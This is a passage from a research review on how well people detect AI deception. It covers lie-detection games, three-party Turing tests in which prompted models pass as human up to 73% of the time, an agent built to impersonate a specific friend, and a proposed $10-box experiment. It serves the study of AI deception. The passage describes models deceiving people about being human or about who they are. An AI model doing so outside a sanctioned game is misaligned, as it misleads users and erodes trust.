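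The 19-point gap overstates how badly the players did. The researchers fitted the formula to sessions in which they had labelled the liar, while a first-time player had seen no such examples. Choosing the agent that used fewer words, a rule players could apply unaided, was right 60.8% of the time, only four points more often than the players were. The researchers also tested this rule on the same data that had shown them that liars wrote less.

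The strongest cue may also come from the prompt. In all three cases, the guilty agent was allowed to lie, but its instructions told it to divert the conversation if the player asked what it was doing or how it did it, and asking a question back is an easy way to do that. An agent that chose its own tactics might not show this cue. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), text classifiers sometimes beat people at spotting lies, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human judges.

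The players' tactics did little to help them. In about 65% of sessions, they asked both agents mostly the same questions, with no clear benefit. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. A few asked one agent what the other would say, as in the riddle of the two guardians, and did about as well as everyone else. Players who accused an agent outright were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for the rest. An accusation may let a liar make a convincing denial, or players may accuse when they have run out of ideas. Chance alone would also produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

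Showing players the formula's prediction might not close the gap either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a lie detector with an AUC of 0.90 reached only 0.76 in their own judgements. They often rejected the detector's high-confidence predictions that someone was lying.

### The Turing test as a test of one lie

A player in RogueAI knows that both suspects are machines. In the Turing test, the machine's central lie is that it is human, and the person questioning it knows to expect that lie. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had undergraduates and online workers chat for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then decide which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games:

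| Program | Given a persona? | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Every language model was told to convince the questioner that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This instruction doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

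Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", but the human competitor only had to be honest, without coaching on how to seem human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

More time may help the questioner. In a second experiment with 15-minute chats, GPT-5 passed as the human in 59.3% of 150 games. This can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73%, because both the model and the chat length changed. Llama used the same persona in both experiments, and its pass rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, but that drop could be due to chance.

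Most questioners made small talk, which models handle well. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. Their verdicts were also more reliable when they considered how the other party handled questions, for example whether it always asked one back. The way the other party handled questions was the best clue in RogueAI too.

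Later tests have used groups and spoken dialogue. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 models met in rooms of four, and after three minutes everyone had to name the humans. People still sometimes mistook models for humans. In the spoken test, *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

### Pretending to be a particular friend

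Passing as a particular person should be harder, especially in front of that person's friends. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a questioner chats for up to ten minutes with a friend and an impersonator of that friend. They must discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so the questioner can't simply ask about a shared memory, such as last year's birthday present.

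The first 30 rounds involved only people, who played for money. The impersonator received $10 if the questioner chose wrongly. Otherwise, the questioner and the real friend received $5 each. Impersonators won 13 rounds, or 43%.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built an agent to imitate the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its harness gave it a personality profile, a short autobiography and relevant passages from ten years of private messages. In ten rounds, the agent and a human friend both pretended to be the author, and the questioner picked the agent as the real author seven times. With so few rounds, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Against the real author, the agent won 7 of 20 rounds (35%), compared with 43% for the human impersonators, but the samples are too small to show which is better.

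The rounds with the agent were also less adversarial. Everyone received $10 whatever the result, and nobody knew that a player might be an AI. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The prompt specified whom the agent should imitate but did not mention a questioner, a rival or winning, so the agent had no reason to plan around what the questioner believed.

The agent mostly gave itself away by overdoing the author's habits. It used too many emojis and opened several messages with the same phrase. It also did not push back when one participant called it incompetent, though the participant expected the real author to. Agreeableness can make a friend suspicious even though it wins trust from strangers.

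### Games that involve no lying

An agent can also beat a person at a question game without deceiving anyone. *Human vs LLM* (Tinke and von Mentlen, 2025) reports that GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games of Guess vs. AI and needed 9 questions to identify its target, while people needed 17. The title calls it a social deduction game, but the abstract credits the win to systematic reasoning and efficient decisions and does not mention lying.

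*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures deduction with a guessing game of up to 20 yes-or-no questions and uses a separate game, Bluffing, for lies. In Bluffing, the person does the lying, and the model has five questions to find out. The 63.5% is therefore best read as evidence that GPT-4o reasons well, not that it deceives well.

Another game without lies gives some idea of what people expect from a model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students each chose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. Someone who expects the others to average 50 should choose about 30. Someone who expects the others to have worked that out should choose a lower number, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. A low number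 therefore suggests that the player expects the opponents to reason well.

The students chose 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and also, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate. They had overestimated both models, which chose 50, but they still won because any number below 50 was enough.

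Someone who expects a model to cooperate may not look for lies. But the students never talked to the models, so the experiment can't show whether they would have believed what the models said. People who expect a rational opponent should also be more careful when that opponent gains by lying, as Diplomacy players were with CICERO.

### The missing experiment

These experiments, together with the week of WhatsApp messages and the quiz, cover different parts of the problem:

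| Study | Was the person warned? | What the person could win | Human control | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | No | Nothing | Yes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 people |
| Liu and colleagues | Mildly | A small chance of £10 | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 708 people with a chat partner |
| Candussio and colleagues | Yes | Nothing | No | GPT-4.1 | 415 sessions |
| Jones and Bergen | Yes | Nothing extra for being right | No, the human was honest | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and others | 1,419 games |
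| Wellyanto and colleagues | About an impersonator, but not about an AI | $10 whatever the result | Yes | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 rounds with the agent |

None of these studies has all three of these features: a contest between one person and one current agent that only one side can win, an agent that is free to lie, and other games in which people play the agent's part for comparison.

A simple experiment could test this. A speaker learns which of two boxes contains $10, then chats with a listener for ten minutes and may say anything. The listener then opens one box and keeps the money if it is there. If the box is empty, the speaker wins. In half of the games, chosen at random, the speaker is an agent prompted to win. In the rest, the speaker is a person who keeps the $10 after a win.

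Under the rules, a listener who ignored the conversation and tossed a coin would win half the time, so that is the baseline. A speaker who reliably wins more than half the games must be misleading people, and one who wins less is giving the answer away. Some models may refuse to lie even in a game, and researchers should count those games separately.

Suppose human speakers win 50% of their games and the agent wins 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games needed with each kind of speaker is

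n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Allowing for a few unusable games, the researchers would need about 390 games with each kind of speaker, or 780 altogether. Detecting a difference of only five points would take about 1,560 with each. The formula assumes a new listener for every game. If each listener played four games with slightly correlated results (0.1), the researchers would need 30% more games.

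At $10 a game, prizes for 780 games would cost at most $7,800, less than half of what Patel spent on Clocktower games with no human players.
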